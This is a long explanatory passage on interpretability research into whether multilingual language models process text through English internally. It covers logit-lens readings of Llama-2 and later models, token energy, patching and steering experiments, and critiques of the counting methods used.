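# Do multilingual language models think in English?

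## The question and the logit lens

A multilingual language model is a neural network that continues text in many languages, usually after training on mostly English text. Researchers disagree about whether such a model works through English internally when it reads French or writes Chinese. Much of the dispute goes back to a small test. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, a prompt containing no English. It listed four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by the French word "fleur" and a blank. The model correctly filled the blank with 花, the Chinese for "flower". When the researchers decoded the states that its middle layers had computed before it reached that answer, they got the English word "flower".

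This result could mean that the model translated "fleur" into English and then the English into Chinese. Many people already believed something like this. Wendler and colleagues quote a 2023 claim in ERR News, an Estonian news service, that the machine "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian". The result could also mean that the middle layers hold a concept that belongs to no language, and that the decoding method, which can only return words, returns the nearest one. In a model trained mostly on English, that word may well be English.

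If a model forms its answers in a space built around English, it may carry English vocabulary, metaphors and cultural assumptions into what it writes in other languages. Both Wendler and colleagues and *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) raise this risk. Whether models think in English also affects how far to trust tools meant to read a model's thoughts, such as the Jacobian lens of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, because English that comes from the tool is not evidence about the model's own language.

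The question is about a model's internal states, which consist of numbers, and not about the language in which the model writes out its reasoning. Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, and anyone can see what language that is in. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a study of models that reason in Japanese, examines whether control over the language of the written reasoning is accompanied by a change in the model's internal states or affects only the written text.

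### How a model arrives at its next word

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Common English words are often a single token, while words in other languages more often need several. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. It generates text by selecting one token, adding it to the end of the sequence and repeating the process.

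Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of numbers. In the smallest Llama-2 the list has 4,096 entries. The vector then goes through a stack of layers (32 in this model). Every layer takes in the vectors at the current position and at all earlier positions, computes an update from them, and adds the update to the vector at the current position. If $h_i^{(j)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $j$, then

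$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

where $f_j$ stands for whatever layer $j$ computes. The vector $h_i^{(j)}$ is a *hidden state*; some papers call it a latent. The layers only ever add to what is already there, so one can picture a running sum at each position, and researchers call that running sum the *residual stream*. The vector has 4,096 entries after every layer. It can also carry a good deal besides a guess at the next word, for example which language the prompt asks for, or something that a later position will need.

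After the last layer the model has to turn 4,096 numbers into 32,000 scores. It first normalises the hidden state, which brings the vector to a standard scale, and then multiplies it by the *unembedding matrix* $W$, which has one row per token. A token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its row with the hidden state, so a token scores high when its row points in much the same direction as the hidden state does. The *softmax* function turns the scores $z$ into probabilities:

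$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{z_s}}$$

In an invented vocabulary of three tokens, scores of 3 for "flower", 1 for 花 and 0 for "table" give probabilities of about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. A lead of two points makes "flower" more than seven times as probable as 花, so a large gap between languages on a chart of probabilities can come from a much smaller gap in scores.

### The logit lens

In ordinary use the unembedding matrix only ever meets the hidden state from the last layer. Yet the earlier hidden states have the same number of entries, so one can multiply them by the same matrix and see what comes out. A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist (2020), tried this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, found that the results often made sense, and called the method the *logit lens*. In the form that Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, use, with the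 final normalisation included, the reading at position $i$ after layer $j$ is

$$p_i^{(j)} = \text{softmax}\left(W \, \text{norm}\left(h_i^{(j)}\right)\right)$$

At the last layer, this is the model's output. At an earlier layer, it is the output the model would give if it skipped all the remaining layers and used the current hidden state as the final one. The method needs no training or extra data. Applying it at every layer for one position gives a *lens trajectory*. The trajectory for "fleur" passes through "flower" before ending at 花.

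The logit lens gives a probability distribution over tokens. Identifying a language from it takes another step, because tokens have no language labels. The token "an", for example, is common in English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues addressed this by using prompts with one obvious continuation, and Chinese words that are a single token and have a single-token English translation. They could then compare the probabilities of 花 and "flower" at each layer. To include words of more than one token, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, fed in each word's tokens one after another, read the probability of each token at the same layer, and multiplied the probabilities.

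Other researchers use methods that don't require a known answer. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) adds up the lens probability of whole scripts, such as Cyrillic or Chinese characters, and separately that of English function words. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* counts tokens only as English or non-English, because Japanese and Chinese share too many characters to tell apart by token. Bayazit and colleagues also let the model write a short continuation from an intermediate state and pass the text to a language classifier. These methods measure different things, though they can all lead to the conclusion that "the middle layers are in English". Bayazit and colleagues therefore treat the internal language as a quantity that nobody observes directly, and each method's result as an estimate of it.

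Zhong and colleagues say that a model "thinks" in a language if its intermediate states, once multiplied by the unembedding matrix, give that language higher probabilities than others. Under this definition, "Llama-2 thinks in English" only describes what the logit lens shows. The lens alone is doubtful evidence that the model also uses English to get from question to answer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens is unreliable even as a guide to some models' predictions.

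### Three hypotheses about the middle layers

Most of the researchers in this dispute start from a similar picture of how the layers divide up the work. As Schut and colleagues describe it, the early layers combine tokens into larger units, so that "Michael" and "Jordan" become one basketball player. The middle layers do something with these units, such as recalling a fact about the player. The late layers choose the word and the token that express the result. The disagreement is over the middle layers, and Schut and colleagues list three hypotheses about the space in which they operate:

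1. **English-centred:** the space centres on English, or on whatever language dominated the training text.
2. **Language-agnostic:** the space belongs to no language, and "cat" and Dutch "kat" have the same representation in it.
3. **Language-specific:** the input language determines the space, so a French prompt leads to processing in French.

Schut and colleagues argue mainly for the English-centred view, that a model makes its key decisions in a space closest to English, whatever the languages of the prompt and the answer. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) adopts the same view as a working assumption and uses the English region of the space as a proxy for the meaning space of every language. Zhong and colleagues defend the wider version, in which a model's internal languages depend on its training mixture, so a model trained on enough Japanese can have Japanese as an internal language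 alongside English or in place of it.

Wendler and colleagues, the best-known defenders of the language-agnostic view, propose that the middle layers contain a "concept space" that lies closer to English words than to words in other languages because of the model's training. They did not take their own "flower" as proof that the model translates through English. In *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, a group that includes most of the same people, defend language-independent concepts with a different method. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) takes the same position on a model with audio input, arguing that the model holds a concept and the lens shows it as the nearest token.

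The main source for the language-specific view is *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (Lim, Aji and Cohn, 2025). Lim and colleagues apply the view only to larger models and argue that smaller ones work in a shared space closest to English. Schut and colleagues say their own work also partly fits the language-specific view, though by the end of their paper they describe the relevant language as the "input/output language". This change makes no difference for a conversation entirely in French, but for translation from French to Chinese it leaves open which of the two languages the middle layers should be in.

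The English-centred and language-agnostic views can be very close. Wendler and colleagues concede that English could count as a pivot language, one the model passes through on its way from one language to another, if the pivot is understood in terms of meaning rather than words. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, stand about halfway between the two views. They propose one space shared by all languages, code and images, which the dominant language "scaffolds", meaning that the logit lens can partly decode the space into that language. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes both an English-centred pathway and a largely language-independent conceptual space in the same analysis.

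The two views still disagree if the English character of the space affects what the model computes. If the middle-layer states are only geometrically close to English tokens, an equally good state from a French prompt should serve the later layers just as well, but if the model forms its choices in English, states and vectors from English text should work better.

### What each hypothesis predicts

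Lens readings are the easiest place to start. For French "fleur" into Chinese, the English-centred view predicts "flower" in the middle layers, and it predicts an English word for every other pair of languages too. In a model trained mainly on Chinese it predicts a Chinese word, even when the model is translating from French into English. Wu and colleagues write the condition as an inequality between similarities. With the dot product as the measure of similarity, and with $w_t$ for the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token $t$, it reads

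$$w_{\text{flower}} \cdot h \; > \; w_{花} \cdot h$$

Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so this is the same as a higher lens probability for "flower". The language-specific view predicts "fleur" instead, or 花 if the relevant language is the output language. Lim and colleagues test for it with multiple-choice questions. They divide the lens probability of the answers in the prompt's language by that of the same answers in English, then take the logarithm. A positive value means the hidden state is closer to the prompt's language.

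The language-agnostic view alone doesn't predict what the lens will show. A concept vector might lie equally near "flower", "fleur" and 花, in which case the lens would show a mixture, or it might lie near no word at all. The view predicts "flower" only with Wendler and colleagues' added claim that concepts lie nearer to English words, and it then makes the same prediction as the English-centred view. A lens reading of "flower" is therefore evidence against the language-specific view but doesn't distinguish between the other two.

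*Activation patching* goes further, because it changes the computation. A researcher runs the model on a source prompt, copies a hidden state, pastes it into a run on a different target prompt, and sees what the model then writes. Suppose the source prompt asks the model to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the target prompt asks it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. Dumas and colleagues consider two possibilities. Concept and language may be independent, so that the hidden state for concept $C$ in language $\ell$ is a sum $z_C + z_\ell$ of two orthogonal parts. Patching should then be able to change the concept from "lemon" to "book" while keeping the output in Chinese. Or the two may be entangled, in which case the model translates "lemon" from French to Chinese by a process specific to that pair of languages, and changing the concept also affects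 the language.

They derive a sharper test from this. Take the hidden states for "book" from prompts in $n$ languages and average them. Under independence,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_k}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} z_{\ell_k}$$

and the concept comes through whole, whatever has happened to the language part. The model should still be able to translate it. Under entanglement the average is a blend of several language-bound books, and the model should be unable to use it. The language-agnostic view predicts success and the language-specific view predicts failure. Dumas and colleagues do not set out a separate prediction for an English-centred space, but such a space ought to pass as well: if German "Buch" and French "livre" both turn into something like English "book" by the middle layers, averaging them does no harm. To tell it from a language-agnostic space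 one would have to compare donors, and see whether states from English prompts work better than states from other languages.

*Steering* makes that kind of comparison. A steering vector $v$ is usually a difference between hidden states, for instance the state for "love" minus the state for "hate", and the researcher adds some multiple of it during a run:

$$h^{(j)} \leftarrow h^{(j)} + \gamma v$$

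with $\gamma$ setting the strength. The text should then turn towards love. One can build such a vector from English sentences or from French ones and use either to steer a model that is writing French. Schut and colleagues reason that in a truly universal space the language of the sentences should make no difference. In an English-centred space the English vector should win, even over the French one, and in a language-specific space the French vector should. The argument assumes that the sentences in each language yield equally clean vectors, which is not obvious for a model that knows English best.

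Lim and colleagues steer by language instead of by topic. They give a model the same questions in English and in another language, and use the average difference between the hidden states as their steering vector. If the shared space lies near English, steering towards English should move the model into that space and bring its answers closer to the ones it gives in English, while steering the other way should make the answers diverge.

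## The Llama-2 experiments with single words

Wendler and colleagues released their "flower" study as a preprint in early 2024 and knew of no earlier attempt to answer the question by experiment. That August, the paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

Meta released the Llama-2 models in 2023. Its paper, *Llama 2* (2023), reports that the training data is 89.70 per cent English, 0.17 per cent German, 0.16 per cent French, and 0.13 per cent each Chinese and Russian. Another 8.38 per cent has no identified language, partly because it includes program code. The training data totals two trillion tokens, of which Wendler and colleagues estimate that 3.4 billion are German and 2.6 billion are Chinese. They treat Llama-2 as multilingual because even these small shares amount to a lot of text, although Meta warned that the models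 might not be suitable for use in languages other than English.

### Prompts with one right answer

The researchers used three tasks. The prompt for the translation task, the one with "fleur", gives four solved pairs, one to a line, and then a fifth word to translate. Its last line breaks off after an opening quotation mark, so the next token has to begin the answer. The researchers took all the lens readings at this quotation mark. The mark has nothing to do with flowers, so any information about flowers found there must have come from earlier positions.

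The repetition task has the same layout, except that each line gives the same word twice in the same language. In the cloze task, the model fills a gap in a sentence after seeing two solved examples. The sentence for "flower" describes something that grows in gardens and that people often give as a gift. The researchers had GPT-4 write these sentences in English, blanked out the target word, and used DeepL, a machine translation service, to translate them into the other languages.

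The researchers started with 139 words, mostly nouns, that are a single token in both Chinese and English. They then translated the list into German, French and Russian and dropped every word that begins with the same token as its English counterpart. French "photographier" shares the token "photo" with "photograph", so a high probability for "photo" could indicate either language. They also dropped words that DeepL translated differently on their own than in the cloze sentence. This left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words. French probably lost the most because so many of its words begin like English ones.

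For a Chinese answer, the probability of the language is essentially the lens probability of one token. In the other languages, a tokenizer can often cut the same word in more than one way, so the researchers added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the word. If $w_\ell$ is the answer in language $\ell$, and $p_n^{(j)}(t)$ is the lens probability of token $t$ at the last position of the prompt after layer $j$, then

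$$P^{(j)}(\ell) = \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{Start}(w_\ell)} p_n^{(j)}(t)$$

For "flower", the set $\text{Start}(w_\ell)$ includes "f", "fl", "flow" and "flower", each with and without a leading space. This can overestimate the word's probability, since "f" could also begin "fish". The probabilities for the different languages don't add up to 1, because the rest of the vocabulary also has some probability.

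The team ran all of these experiments on the three sizes of Llama-2, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and 32, 40 and 80 layers. The hidden states of the two larger models have 5,120 and 8,192 entries. The models share one vocabulary, so the same words work for all of them.

### English first, then Chinese

For Chinese answers, the translation and cloze tasks showed the same pattern at every model size. In the first half of the layers, neither the correct Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose steeply. It then declined while the Chinese word's probability slowly grew, overtook it, and rose sharply in the last five layers. German, French and Russian answers showed the same pattern.

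The language of the source word had zero probability in every layer, so Wendler and colleagues left it out of their translation charts. The language-specific view therefore fails on these prompts, at least in the form that predicts "fleur".

Robert West heads the laboratory behind the study. He said the answers from before the final layer were the English translation most of the time, according to *Does Artificial Intelligence work in English?*, an ETH Board news article from early 2024.

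Two probabilities out of 32,000 leave open what the rest of the vocabulary is doing, so the researchers also tracked the entropy of each lens reading:

$$H = -\sum_t p(t) \log_2 p(t)$$

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread across tokens. It would be about 15 bits if all 32,000 tokens were equally likely. In the first half of the layers it was about 14 bits, equivalent to some 16,000 equally likely tokens. It dropped sharply just as English rose, reaching between 1 and 2 bits in the 70B model, equivalent to two to four tokens. It then stayed low, apart from a slight rebound during the change from English to Chinese. So when the lens gives "flower" a higher probability than 花 in the middle layers, only a handful of tokens are likely candidates.

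The curves are averages over many prompts, so an even split between English and Chinese could mean that every prompt is in between or that half the prompts have already switched. To follow single prompts, the researchers drew a two-dimensional map of German-to-Chinese translation in the 70B model. They defined the distance between a hidden state and a token as the negative logarithm of the token's lens probability, and used these distances to position the states and tokens. The English tokens formed one cluster and the Chinese tokens another. Each prompt's path passed through the English cluster before it reached the Chinese one. The clusters suggest that a state that gives "mountain" a high probability also raises the probability of other English words. But the map uses the same lens probabilities as the curves, so it isn't independent evidence for them.

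### How much of a hidden state the lens can see

Lens readings can't show whether the English-centred view or the language-agnostic one is right, so Wendler and colleagues also examined the hidden states directly, as points in space.

Suppose that the rows of the unembedding matrix all lay in some smaller space inside the 8,192 dimensions of the 70B model. One could then split a hidden state $h$ into a part inside that space and a part at right angles to it, and the score of any token $t$ would be

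$$w_t \cdot h = w_t \cdot h_{\text{in}} + w_t \cdot h_{\text{out}} = w_t \cdot h_{\text{in}}$$

The outside part adds nothing to any score, so the logit lens does not show it. Later layers can still use it because they take in the whole vector.

In the real model the rows span all 8,192 dimensions, so the lens misses no direction completely. However, the rows are spread unevenly. The first quarter of their principal components (perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the rows vary along them) accounts for half of the variation, and the first 54 per cent accounts for 80 per cent. A hidden state can therefore point mostly in directions that have little effect on the scores.

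The researchers measured how far this is the case with a quantity they call *token energy*. In terms of the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and with $v$ for the number of tokens, its square is

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_{t}\cos^2(h, w_t)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{s}\sum_{t}\cos^2(w_s, w_t)}$$

The numerator measures how well the hidden state lines up with the tokens on average, and the denominator measures how well the tokens line up with one another. The energy is 1, or 100 per cent, when the hidden state lines up with the tokens as well as a typical token does.

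When the 70B model translated into Chinese, its hidden states had an energy of about 20 per cent through most of the layers. The formula gives $E^2$, so their average squared cosine with the tokens was only about 0.04 times the typical value for a token. If the token vectors filled their smaller space evenly, $E^2$ would be exactly the share of the hidden state's squared length that lies inside that space. With an energy of 20 per cent, 4 per cent would lie inside and 96 per cent outside, where the lens can't detect it.

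The lens can give a very confident reading even when it picks up so little of a state. By the researchers' figures, normalised hidden states in this model have a length of about 90 and token vectors a length of about 1.5, so a score is roughly 137 times the cosine. A very slight tilt towards English can therefore make English dominate a reading. If the cosine for "flower" is just 0.02 higher than the cosine for 花, the scores differ by about 2.7 and the lens makes "flower" fifteen times as probable.

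The two measures together divide the 70B model's work on these prompts into three phases:

| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Leading language in the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

The energy doesn't rise when English appears. If the English word "flower" were ready for output at layer 41, one would expect the model's hidden state to move towards the token vectors there. It moves towards them only from layer 71, as Chinese replaces English. Wendler and colleagues conclude that the middle layers work in a space partly at right angles to the space of words.

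The evidence is weaker than the contrast between the phases suggests. Even in the last layers, energy reaches only about 30 per cent, or 9 per cent in squared terms. After the final layer, the model only has to pick a token at this position, yet most of its state is still not aligned with the output token embeddings. Low energy alone therefore doesn't show that a state represents concepts.

The energy measure may also be misleading. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, found that the unembedding matrix of Llama-2 responds to one direction far more strongly than to any other, and that this direction largely reflects how common a token is. If most token vectors have a large component in that direction, they resemble one another for a reason unrelated to meaning, which raises the denominator of the formula. A hidden state without that component could then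 have a low energy even if it points quite well towards the right word.

Cancedda also examined the 5 per cent of directions to which the unembedding matrix responds least, where the logit lens is most likely to miss what a model stores. Removing these directions from the 13B model's hidden states made it clearly worse at predicting English text, so the model does use information that the lens overlooks. But it mostly uses these directions to handle unneeded attention. An attention head, the component that fetches information from earlier positions, always has to spread a fixed amount of attention over them. When it has nothing to fetch, it puts the surplus on the first token of the text, and signals in the low-response directions make this harmless.

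When Cancedda left these signals intact, removing another quarter of the directions after layer 12 raised the average prediction loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. Some of what the lens misses may therefore be spare capacity. But these tests used ordinary English text, and a model might need more of the space when it translates.

### Concepts biased towards English

Wendler and colleagues propose a function for each phase. In the first, the model processes its input and isn't yet preparing an answer, which would explain why the lens returns almost nothing but noise. In the second, the hidden state represents a concept, which lies near the tokens that can express it and nearest to the English ones. The state also contains information about the prompt's context and the target language, which keeps the token energy low. In the third, the model turns the concept into a word in the target language and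 discards the information it no longer needs.

The researchers use a three-dimensional sketch to show how a concept that belongs to no language could be read out as English. They picture all the vectors on a globe, with the tokens around the equator. The left-right axis represents language, with English on the left and Chinese on the right. The front-back axis represents the concept, in this case sweetness, and the vertical axis is left for context and everything else. A hidden state starts at the north pole, at right angles to every token. The middle layers turn it towards sweetness, and the last layers turn it along the equator to the Chinese word 甜.

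The English reading in between comes from the positions of the tokens. In the sketch, English tokens have a larger component along the concept axis than Chinese ones. For example, with invented coordinates in the order (language, concept, other), English "sweet" could be at (−0.6, 0.8, 0), Chinese 甜 at (0.9, 0.44, 0), and a hidden state at (0, 0.6, 0.8). The hidden state's dot product is 0.48 with "sweet" and 0.26 with 甜, so the English token scores higher even though the hidden state has no component along the language axis.

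The sketch shows only that this could happen without a translation into English. The researchers call it strongly simplified and concede that they understand little about the structure of the real concept space.

The researchers measured lens probabilities, entropies and angles at each layer. They interpreted these measurements to mean that the middle layers handle concepts, that the unseen part of the hidden state contains context and the target language, and that the last layers discard information. They never changed a hidden state to test the effect on the output, though the same group did so in its later patching experiments. Their explanation for the pull towards English, the make-up of the training data, was plausible but untested because the study didn't include a model trained mostly on another language.

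West kept to this distinction in public, presenting the English readings as an observation and the concept space as something the team "theorize". The opening lines of the ETH Board article are less precise, saying that such models "seem to use English internally".

### The repetition task

An exception to this pattern occurred when Llama-2 only had to repeat a Chinese word. The probability of Chinese in the logit lens then rose together with that of English or even faster. With German, French and Russian, English still rose first, but the prompt's language rose earlier than in the other two tasks.

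Oddly, English appears even when the task is to copy a word already in the prompt. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model first has to recognise that the task is copying, which takes some understanding of meaning. In their account, this understanding happens in concept space, which lies near English.

They link the Chinese exception to tokens. All of their Chinese words are single tokens, against 55 per cent of the French words, 43 per cent of the German and 13 per cent of the Russian. When a word has its own token, the model can presumably copy that token from the prompt to the answer. When a word is split into several tokens, the model has to put them together first, which they think takes it through the English-biased concept space. If so, a vocabulary designed around English would make text in other languages take more tokens and also push it through English-like states.

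Their results for Estonian are evidence against this explanation. They tested the 7B model on 99 Estonian words, only one of which is a single token. If single tokens were the cause, Estonian should have shown the English-first pattern at least as strongly as Russian. Instead, in the repetition task it behaved most like Chinese and overtook English in the middle layers. Perhaps the model can copy a word from the prompt piece by piece without going through its meaning, especially when it has barely learned the word. Bayazit and colleagues, who later ran similar prompts, point out that copying can rely on a form already present in the context. That would explain the Estonian result, but not why the model treated Russian differently.

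The pattern was more familiar in the other Estonian tasks. In translation the model got fewer words right than in the larger languages, but English still appeared in earlier layers than Estonian. The cloze task was too hard for the model, which gave the expected Estonian word a probability of 0 per cent after the last layer. That probability was slightly above zero in the middle layers, where the lens showed English. The researchers note that the model might have done better if they had accepted synonyms or had human experts write the sentences.

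### Reruns and limits

Wendler and colleagues repeated the Chinese tasks on Mistral-7B, a model from the French company Mistral, and got results consistent with those from Llama-2. *OpenSeal* (2026), a project to build an open language model for Southeast Asia, later applied their Chinese cloze task to two 7B models at successive points in training. The first model's added multilingual data consisted only of parallel text, meaning sentences paired with their translations, while the second's was ordinary multilingual text. English was more prominent in the first model.

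The fullest rerun, by Bayazit and colleagues, dates from September 2026. They built new repetition, cloze and translation prompts, including more than 16,000 for translation among nine languages. They tested Llama-2-7B and two models with more multilingual training, Aya-23-8B and Apertus-8B. In Llama-2, English often kept a fairly high probability even when it was neither the source nor the target language. English competed less with the target language in Aya-23 and less still in Apertus, where the target language's probability rose earlier. The rerun confirms the original observation for Llama-2 but casts doubt on whether it holds for multilingual models in general.

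The two sets of prompts aren't quite comparable. Bayazit and colleagues didn't exclude words that begin with the same token as their English equivalents, so when the answer is in French or Spanish, some of the probability they count as English may also belong to that language. This is hardly a problem for answers in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese. Llama-2 is also a weak multilingual model by current standards. On the multilingual exam questions that Bayazit and colleagues used to rank their models, the 7B version scored 27.7 per cent, against 40.1 for Aya-23 and 53.1 for Apertus.

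Wendler and colleagues state several limits. Their method needs access to a model's internal weights, so they could not test the closed commercial models that most people use. The lens only approximates what the model would output next, and everything else in the hidden state adds noise to the analysis. They left it to later work to test whether the pull towards English changes what a model writes, such as the emotional tone it gives a word. They also describe their tasks as toy-like. Each prompt calls for a single word, either after a row of solved examples or to fill a gap in a short definition, and the researchers chose words that are single tokens in English. They wanted later studies to go beyond single tokens and to include popular uses and culturally sensitive questions.

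## Lens readings in ordinary text, factual recall and reasoning

Each Llama-2 prompt called for one predictable word. A model that writes a whole sentence also has to choose verbs, articles and word order, and it can usually continue in several sensible ways. Schut and colleagues, who presented their work at a 2025 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested whether English also appears in the middle layers when models write whole sentences. They had four models write in Dutch, French, German and Chinese and looked for an English equivalent of each word.

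### Free writing in four languages

Schut and colleagues had each model generate 720 sentences from short openings such as the French "Il a vu un" ("He saw a"). The number matches their dataset, which has ten openings for each of 72 words. GPT-4o drafted the openings, and native speakers corrected them. The researchers decoded each layer's hidden states into their most probable tokens. They counted a word as routed through English if an English equivalent was among these tokens.

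One opening was "Le bateau naviguait en douceur sur l'" ("The boat sailed gently on the"). Llama-3.1-70B continued it with "eau au calme du lac. Le soleil", slightly odd French for "water in the calm of the lake. The sun". The lens showed English words for "eau", "lac" and "soleil" but not for "du" and "Le".

For each model, the table gives the percentage of words that counted as routed through English and the number of training languages the researchers list. Gemma comes from Google, Mixtral from Mistral and Aya from Cohere.

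| Model | Training languages | Dutch | French | German | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 72 | 67 | 72 | 71 | 70 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69 | 63 | 71 | 69 | 68 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 51 | 57 | 58 | 55 | 55 |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 58 | 49 | 50 | 41 | 50 |

So English readings aren't limited to word lists. Across the four models, those trained on more languages tend to route less through English, but training coverage doesn't explain the differences between languages within a model. In Llama, Dutch has a lower English-routing share than French and German, even though they are among its eight languages and Dutch isn't. Aya's training covers all four languages, and Dutch has the highest share. Schut and colleagues also suggest that smaller models route more through English because they have less room for separate representations. However, Aya is half the size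 of Llama and has the lowest average share.

Nouns and verbs often had an English reading, but in Llama and Aya, prepositions, determiners and conjunctions seldom did. Schut and colleagues therefore apply the English-centred view only to words that carry meaning, and conclude that the models process grammatical words in the language of the prompt.

Part of this contrast may come from the method. French "du" corresponds to two English words, "of the", and the lens reads one token at a time. The two kinds of words also depend on each other. Once a model has written "Le", it can continue with "soleil" ("sun") but not with "lune" ("moon"), because "lune" is feminine and English nouns have no gender to guide that choice. A hidden state that the lens reads as "sun" must therefore also contain some French grammar, or the model would sometimes choose a noun that doesn't fit.

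The researchers also suggest that models may plan words ahead in English. When Llama continued the Dutch "Ze telen hun eigen" ("They grow their own"), the lens showed "growing" several tokens before the model wrote "kweken" ("grow"). But the prompt already contains "telen", which means much the same, so "growing" may reflect what the model had just read. The researchers count "fruit" in the same sentence as an English choice, although the Dutch word is also "fruit".

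### How often English would turn up by chance

The counting rule is generous because a single suitable reading counts as routing, whatever the other layers show. The researchers used an English spelling dictionary to pick out the English words among the readings. They then gave GPT-4o this list, the written word and its context, and asked it to choose the most similar entry and grade the match from 1 to 5. An exact translation gets a 5 and a close synonym a 4, and both count as routing.

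The instructions to GPT-4o include five worked examples, each with a list of 11 to 14 entries. One example uses the Dutch word "waarop" (literally "on which"), and its list includes "hicks", "spiral", "hometown" and "how". The sample answer is "how", with a score of 4, so "waarop" would count as routed through English.

With a list this long, even unrelated readings will sometimes produce a match. If each of $n$ entries has a probability $q$ of getting a 4 or 5 by accident, and the entries are independent, the probability of at least one match is

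$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If each of the 12 entries in a list had a 1 per cent chance of matching a word by accident, 11 per cent of words would have a match. With a 5 per cent chance, 46 per cent would, which is close to Aya's average. The entries in real lists aren't independent, because they follow the topic of the sentence. The list for "vrienden" ("friends"), from a sentence about a weekend in a cottage, includes "weekend", "family" and "parents". Such a list is more likely than a random one to contain a synonym of any given word in the sentence.

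Schut and colleagues don't report how often words would match by chance. They could have estimated this by grading each word against the list from another position in the same sentence. The rule rarely finds a match for prepositions and determiners, which suggests that chance doesn't explain all the matches. But these words also have few synonyms, which makes chance matches less likely. The table therefore gives an upper estimate of English routing under this rule, and the true figure could be much lower.

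Words spelled the same in both languages, such as Dutch "water", are another source of false matches. The researchers show the share of such words separately in their charts. They may have missed some in German, because they counted no shared spellings between German and English in the dataset, although "Bus", "Film", "Radio" and "Taxi" differ from the English words only in the capital letter.

The problem of shared spellings also affects the lists given to GPT-4o. "Van" is in three of the five examples, and in a Dutch sentence it is far more likely to be the Dutch word for "of" than the vehicle. But Chinese has no spellings in common with English, and its figures still range from 41 to 71 per cent, so shared spellings can't be the main reason the figures are high.

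The lens also picks up words that have no apparent connection with the text, so a word can appear in the readings without being a step towards the model's answer. While Llama wrote a Dutch sentence about a woman who likes shopping and chatting with her friends, the readings included Dutch sexual vocabulary. The researchers put the rate of explicit words in Llama's readings at 18.35 per cent for Dutch and 6.25 per cent for English. They suggest that this may be because Llama's safety training didn't cover Dutch.

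### Chinese text from Wikipedia

Wu and colleagues made a stricter comparison using human-written text. They gave Llama-3 the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia passages. For each, they compared the lens probability of the next Chinese token with that of its English translation, or of the translation's first token. They also plotted the probability each token would have if all were equally likely, a chance baseline that Schut and colleagues' count lacks.

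Neither token rose above chance in the early layers. The English token was clearly ahead from about layer 17 until layer 31 of 32. The pattern from the Llama-2 word lists therefore also occurs in natural Chinese text.

Wu and colleagues used natural text but tested only selected positions. The next token had to be a complete Chinese word with an entry in a Chinese-English dictionary, and its English translation had to be a single token. In their example, Llama-3 splits the sentence 今天是开心的一天 ("Today is a happy day") into six tokens. Only 今天 ("today") and 是 ("is") are complete words, and only 今天 has a single-token translation, so it is the only token that passes every filter. The test therefore provides little evidence about words that the model has to assemble from several tokens, or about grammatical particles with no clear English equivalent.

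A second measure covers whole texts. Wu and colleagues first estimated how strongly each token points to a language from its frequency in large collections of web text. A token that is three times as frequent in English as in Chinese text gets a probability of 75 per cent for English, if these are the only two languages considered. They then weighted these estimates by the lens probabilities:

$$p(\ell \mid h) \propto \sum_{t} p(\ell \mid t)\, p_{\text{lens}}(t \mid h)$$

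Here $\ell$ is a language, $t$ a token and $h$ a hidden state. Across thousands of Wikipedia sentences, English had the highest probability in the intermediate layers when Llama models processed Chinese, and Chinese led only in the final layers. This measure doesn't need a translation of each word, but it doesn't check whether the English readings mean the same as the Chinese text. The token comparison is therefore better evidence that the readings contain the right English word.

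Wu and colleagues noticed that Llama models also tend to switch to English after a complete Chinese sentence. An English reading at that point may simply reflect that the model is about to output English. This can't explain English readings at positions where the Chinese token ranks first in the last layer, but it matters for averages over whole texts.

### Arithmetic and code

Wu and colleagues tested whether English readings also appear when a model processes sums and computer programs, which aren't human languages. If the readings only came from translation, they shouldn't appear there.

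Wu and colleagues gave Llama-3 unfinished equations such as "8=5+" and compared the lens probabilities of the answer as a numeral ("3") and as a word ("three"). Across 1,123 equations, the two had similar probabilities until about layer 25, after which the numeral led. So the number words didn't dominate as English had in the Chinese text. They also projected the hidden states for 100 equations onto a plane together with the token vectors for the numerals and number words. The states passed through the region of the English number words before they reached the numerals.

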